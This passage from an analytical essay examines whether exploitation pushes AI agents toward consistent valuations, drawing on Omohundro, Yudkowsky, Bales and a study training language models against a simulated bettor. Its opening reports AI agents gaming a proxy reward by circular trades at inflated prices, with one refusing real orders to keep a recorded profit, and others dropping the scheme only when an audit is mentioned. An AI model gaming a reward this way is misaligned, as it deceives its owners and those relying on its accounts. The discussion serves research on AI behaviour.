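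Neither roaster drained the other, though this resembles a money pump in that the goods and the debts go around in a circle. Both roasters got what they were after, so their valuations may have been entirely consistent with their target, which was a proxy reward. The loss fell on whoever wanted a healthy business or relied on the accounts. In the run with the $12,000 kilogram, one roaster later turned away orders from both retailers because filling them would have used up the overpriced beans and wiped out the recorded profit.

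Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every such proposal, even though it had the same target. The other models stopped trading at inflated prices when the researchers added a single sentence that either warned of an audit or prohibited fraud. They then pursued the target by other means, such as selling coffee below cost.

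## Whether exploitation would make an agent's valuations consistent

If an agent keeps losing money to traders, both the agent and its developers have a reason to change its valuations. Some writers on AI safety have concluded that highly capable agents will end up with consistent valuations however they were built. Even if they are right, an agent can become consistent in several ways, some of which change what it is trying to achieve.

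### From exploitation to expected utility

The argument comes mainly from two AI researchers, Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), Omohundro predicted that advanced AI systems would try to approximate rational economic behaviour. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he reasoned that competitors have an incentive to find an agent's inconsistencies and profit from them, so both markets and natural selection push agents toward rationality. But these pressures affect only the faults that some competitor already exploits. Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to look for every possible fault in itself and remove those it could fix without using too many resources.

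*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) shows that inconsistent prices can leave an agent worse off even when no trader exploits them. In one example, Robert runs a hospital and wants to save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. He could spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one life, $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three, or $10,000 on hygiene training that saves a hundred. If he pays for the transplant and turns down the other two, he saves one life when he could have saved 103 for $110,000. If no single price per life fits Robert's choices, he could save more lives by reallocating the same money, though this holds only roughly when some options are large compared with the budget. Robert doesn't value money for its own sake, so the price per life measures money's instrumental value.

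Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, splits the argument into three premises:

1. Trades can lead an agent to a sure loss if it violates any of the axioms of expected-utility theory.
2. AI systems at least as capable as people will not be exploitable in this way.
3. Knowing that such systems act as if they maximize expected utility helps us predict what they will do.

Bales rejects all three. The premise about sure losses fails for the continuity axiom. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C. Continuity requires it to prefer a gamble between A and C to a certain B if the chance of A is high enough. An agent that won't accept any risk of C violates this axiom. It would pay a penny to remove even a one-in-a-billion risk of C. That may be a bad bargain, but it isn't a sure loss, because C might have happened. An AI that considered some outcome infinitely bad could behave this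 way. This weakens the argument only slightly, since similar theorems exist without continuity. Agents with incomplete preferences may be a bigger exception, although Bales suspects that the money pump against them works.

The premise about prediction fails because any behaviour maximizes some utility function. Bales thinks adding assumptions about AI systems' preferences could make the premise hold, for example the assumption that their utility functions will be fairly simple. Any prediction would then depend largely on those assumptions.

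### What consistency costs

The remaining premise is that capable AI will avoid exploitation, because people put so much work into making AI systems competent. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, this work should gradually remove the problem. *AI prediction case study 5* makes the basic objection to Omohundro's version. It accepts that other agents could exploit an AI that doesn't maximize expected utility, but denies that this alone would drive the AI to start doing so.

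Bales offers company boards as a counterexample. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer plan X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. If the three form a board and decide by majority vote, the board has a preference cycle, even though no member does. Companies let their boards vote this way despite fierce competition, presumably because the cycles do them little harm or voting has other advantages.

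An agent gains from being consistent only if somebody knows about its inconsistency, wants to exploit it and has something suitable to trade. Even then, a trader who can't find a money pump can still exploit the agent by lying to it or using better information. Making the agent consistent also uses effort that could have gone into teaching it about financial markets, and making every decision consistent with every other takes an enormous amount of computation. Bales adds that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do. This may be because people's more detailed preferences can conflict in more ways.

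AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a page written mainly by Katja Grace, lists four conditions for an agent to reform itself. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, the likely loss must be large enough to matter, the agent must treat the loss as a reason to change, and it must be able to alter its own preferences. The third condition may not hold, because an agent that pays to go around a preference cycle considers each swap an improvement and could conclude that the money was well spent. Grace concludes that there is some pressure toward consistency, but that it may often be too weak to matter. Bales similarly expects pressure mainly in situations that an AI meets often or where exploitation is a serious risk.

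Yudkowsky accepted that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation, but he argued that people might not be able to find the remaining faults in an AI much more intelligent than they are, so it would look consistent to them. The superhuman Go program KataGo is evidence against relying on this, because a human expert learned to exploit a weakness in it that another program had found.

### Competition between agents

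Consistency could also spread without any agent deciding to become consistent. *Agency and Coherence* describes a population of self-copying agents with random reflexes. Some waste effort turning one situation into another and back again. Others keep moving toward situations that help them reproduce, so they leave more copies. Once consistent agents are common, they can also exploit the inconsistent ones, which adds to the selection pressure for consistency. Most machine-learning models train alone, so they face a weaker version of this pressure.

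A comment on the post points out that a small advantage in speed can outweigh occasional mistakes. Suppose a consistent agent takes 1 unit of time per step, while a sloppier one takes 0.99 but has a 1% chance of error at each step. In a race, the sloppier agent wins if it makes no errors. Its chance of making none in *n* steps is 0.99ⁿ, which is above one half for up to 68 steps. The consistent agent becomes the favourite only in longer races, unless it can also exploit its rival's mistakes.

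Competition also has little effect on agents that don't care about what they lose. Steven Byrnes gives the example of a play stock market in a class of unruly high-school students. The students don't care about ending up with a lot of pretend money, but they all enjoy making the prices display their favourite numbers, such as 666. The market will be full of obvious arbitrage opportunities that nobody bothers to take.

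One reply is that these students will soon run out of pretend money, leaving the market to players who trade more sensibly. This requires at least one player who wants the money. Even then, the prices become consistent because the other students can no longer trade, not because what they want has changed. *Arbitrage Rationality Equilibrium* (Nau and McCardle, 1991) similarly treats the absence of arbitrage as a kind of rationality that belongs to the market. On this account, individuals appear to optimize deliberately because they have adapted to a market without arbitrage.

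A better reply is that AI developers don't train systems to be indifferent to results. Training that scores an agent on how a long task turns out will penalize it for going in circles, whether or not anyone trades with it. Byrnes accepts this as a reason to expect AI systems to care about outcomes. But it is a prediction about how developers will train AI, which the consistency theorems can't establish. It also leaves open whether an AI will care about other things as well, such as keeping humans in control.

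### Which valuation changes

The robot outside the locked room values its position with a key at 8 instead of 4, so it pays a trader 4 coins for a useless key. It can stop this loss in three ways.

| Repair | What changes in the robot | What it can still cost the robot's owner |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the subgoal's price | The entry of 8 becomes 4 | Nothing |
| Adopt the subgoal as a final goal | Holding a key at the end scores 4 extra points | 4 coins for each useless key |
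| Refuse the trade | The robot no longer buys keys | Battery charge spent fetching useless keys, and the benefit of useful ones |

Correcting the price is the only change that is sure to serve the original goal. If the robot instead came to want keys for their own sake, its values would be consistent but wrong, and its owner would still pay for keys that open nothing.

Refusing to buy keys protects the robot from the trader but leaves the wrong entry in its table. The robot will still waste battery charge fetching a useless key itself. It will also turn down good offers. After the first move, when a key is worth 6, it would refuse to buy one for 2 coins and miss a gain of 4.

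The consistency condition doesn't determine which repair the agent makes. The position is worth 8 before the move and the result is worth 4 after it, and the robot can remove this mismatch by lowering the first number or raising the second. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about someone whose preferences among three pizza toppings form a cycle. Any of the six ways to rank the toppings would stop the person from paying to end up where they started.

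Grace expects agents that reform to resemble their old selves but be less conflicted. For example, a creature that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from 10 to 15 blue balls will probably settle on a price of about 12, and is unlikely to develop an unrelated desire, such as to ride a dolphin. This is plausible, but an agent that fits this description could still have resolved its conflict in the wrong way. A robot that has come to want keys for their own sake also resembles its old self and is less conflicted.

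An agent could even have a good reason to turn a means into an end. In the talk, Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the example of an agent that adds a desire for retribution to its utility function and lets others see that it has done so. If this deters attackers, the change serves the agent's original goal. If an attack comes anyway, the agent will retaliate even when doing so works against that goal.

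An inconsistent AI may also have reasons to keep its inconsistent preferences. Bales considers an AI that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and that is training a successor. If it made the successor consistent by having it prefer A to C, the successor would pay to get A instead of C. The first AI prefers C to A, so it would see this as paying for a worse result.

### Whether abandoning a goal is irrational

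Omohundro expected rational agents to protect their final goals. For example, an agent that loves books should try to avoid acquiring the goal of burning them, because it would then work against what it wants now. If he is right, an agent that could choose how to fix an inconsistency between its instrumental and final values would correct the value it places on the means and keep its final goal.

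Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes instrumental rationality as adopting suitable means to one's ends. Southan and colleagues argue that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't violate this requirement, because it never fails to take a required means to a goal it has. It can take all the required means before the change, and afterwards it no longer has the goal.

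One critic of the paper discusses a version of one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight. She paints all day, doesn't press the button, and has no interest in the wall the next morning. The critic argues that she was irrational on the first day because she still wanted a blue wall, knew she had to keep the goal to get one, and decided not to keep it.

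Southan and colleagues reply that the requirement doesn't apply when the means is the goal itself, since Marian can't fail at a goal she no longer has. But the requirement is to take the necessary means, and on the first day she fails to take one. The critic's argument is therefore stronger, at least for agents that judge the future by their present goals.

An artificial agent need not work that way. Suppose the robot can rewrite its scores before its first move, so that the tin scores 10. If it judges the result by its present scores, it loses 6 points by rewriting them, because it will end up with a tin instead of a parcel. If it judges each result by the scores it will have at the time, it loses nothing, and it could score even higher by assigning 1,000 points to holding nothing. Whether an agent protects its goal therefore depends on how it evaluates the future, which its designers or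 training determine.

Southan and colleagues accept that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, and they don't predict that AI systems will abandon their goals. Current systems rarely choose whether to keep their goals, because their developers decide how to train them.

### Repair by search and by training

The most direct repair is to recompute the stored values by search. If the robot with the entry of 8 looks one move ahead, it finds that the best it can get is a tin and can replace the 8 with a 4. A single pass backwards through the table from the final scores corrects every entry. The final scores stay fixed, so this method can't turn a means into an end. In a large problem, though, the search has to stop early and rely on stored values again. Even very long searches didn't protect KataGo from the program trained against it.

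Developers can also train an agent to reduce the mismatch between each stored value and the next. Suppose having the key has a stored value of 3 and being in the room has a value of 10. Temporal-difference learning changes only the earlier value, so the 3 rises toward 10. A program that minimizes the mismatch by adjusting both values could instead move them to 6.5, even though the 10 was correct. If the final scores are fixed, further training can bring both values up to 10. If they aren't, a table with 7 in every row would also have no mismatches, although it would contain no information about the goal.

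### Training against a simulated bettor

A similar problem appeared in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, where Dragonevskiy (2026) trained language models against a simulated bettor. The model gives probabilities for related claims, such as a claim and its negation. The bettor looks for a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees it a profit, and training penalizes the model by the amount of that profit. The bettor also looks for claims whose probabilities change when the question is asked in a different format or language.

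Dragonevskiy explains why ordinary training may leave such differences in place. Suppose half of the training text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from an author with a different style who denies it. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a higher probability when a question resembles the first author's style. If the probabilities are 60% and 40%, a bettor can make 20 cents by buying a $1 bet on the claim for 40 cents and selling it for 60. More text of the same kind doesn't help, because the model already predicts it correctly.

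The main experiments used a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. In the first, training against the bettor nearly eliminated contradictions between the probabilities the model gave to claims and to their negations, but in two of the four runs its accuracy on chains of comparisons fell to chance. Some of the models that failed gave every claim a probability near 50%, while others gave extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but had little connection to the truth.

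Dragonevskiy then added a penalty for wrong probabilities on claims with known answers and ran each method ten times.

| Training | Profit from negations (median) | Profit from different formats (mean) | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 | 55.3% |
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83.2% |
| Facts, known answers and bettor | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 84.8% |

Training on facts alone made the model much more accurate but not more consistent, which is some evidence against the idea that competence brings consistency. With both the bettor and the known answers, eight of the ten runs met the standard for stability. When Dragonevskiy removed the bettor but kept the known answers, the profit from different formats was 0.137 per unit staked, so the bettor was responsible for the improvement on formats. The known answers alone did reduce the profit from negations, to 0.118.

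An alternative that takes less compute is to adjust the model's probabilities to the nearest consistent set when it answers, without further training. This doesn't always improve accuracy, because forcing two answers to agree can move the better one away from the truth. The adjustment raised accuracy on pairs of a claim and its negation from 52.7% to 61.2%, but lowered it on pairs of paraphrases from 50.0% to 46.8%.

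The method was less reliable on a model with 7 billion parameters, where one of four runs collapsed. Four later runs with adjusted settings did not collapse, but four runs are too few to show that the problem is solved. Even before this training, the larger model was almost certain of nearly all its answers, right or wrong, so some of its apparent consistency may have come from overconfidence.

These experiments tested beliefs about facts such as capital cities and the heights of mountains, not the values of subgoals. To use the method on subgoals, a trainer would need a substitute for the known answers, such as fixed values for the final results. Without one, a model could eliminate the bettor's profit by coming to value the means for their own sake.

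### Markets inside an agent

In Eric Baum's Hayek machine and the later systems in which small programs buy control from each other, trade between an agent's own parts pushes the agent toward consistency. These programs need money to act, so one that keeps overpaying eventually can't bid, whereas the students in Byrnes's classroom can ignore their losses.

The market's rules determine whether prices match true instrumental values. Suppose the robot is in the room with one move left. One program can pick up the parcel for 10 points, and another can take the tin for 4. If each bids what it can earn and the winner pays the second-highest bid, the parcel program wins and pays 4. The program that entered the room receives only 4 for a position worth 10, so the room's price is too low and, as a result, so is the key's.

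Adding a duplicate of the parcel program fixes this, and the best version of the market that Chang and colleagues tested used such duplicates. Both copies bid 10, the winner pays 10, and the program that entered the room receives the full value of the position. If the programs that enter the room and fetch the key also have duplicates, the price of having the key is 10 by the same reasoning. Without duplicates, paying the previous winner the highest bid would risk a market bubble.

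The programs also need enough practice for money to pass back from the goal to the early steps, and they have to adjust their bids to the situation. A program with one fixed bid can't correctly price a key that is worth 6 after the first move and nothing after the second. Finally, the money that enters the market has to reward the intended goal. If the designers also pay 4 points for holding a key at the end, the programs will include those points in their bids, and the robot will buy keys that don't open anything, even if the market is perfectly competitive.
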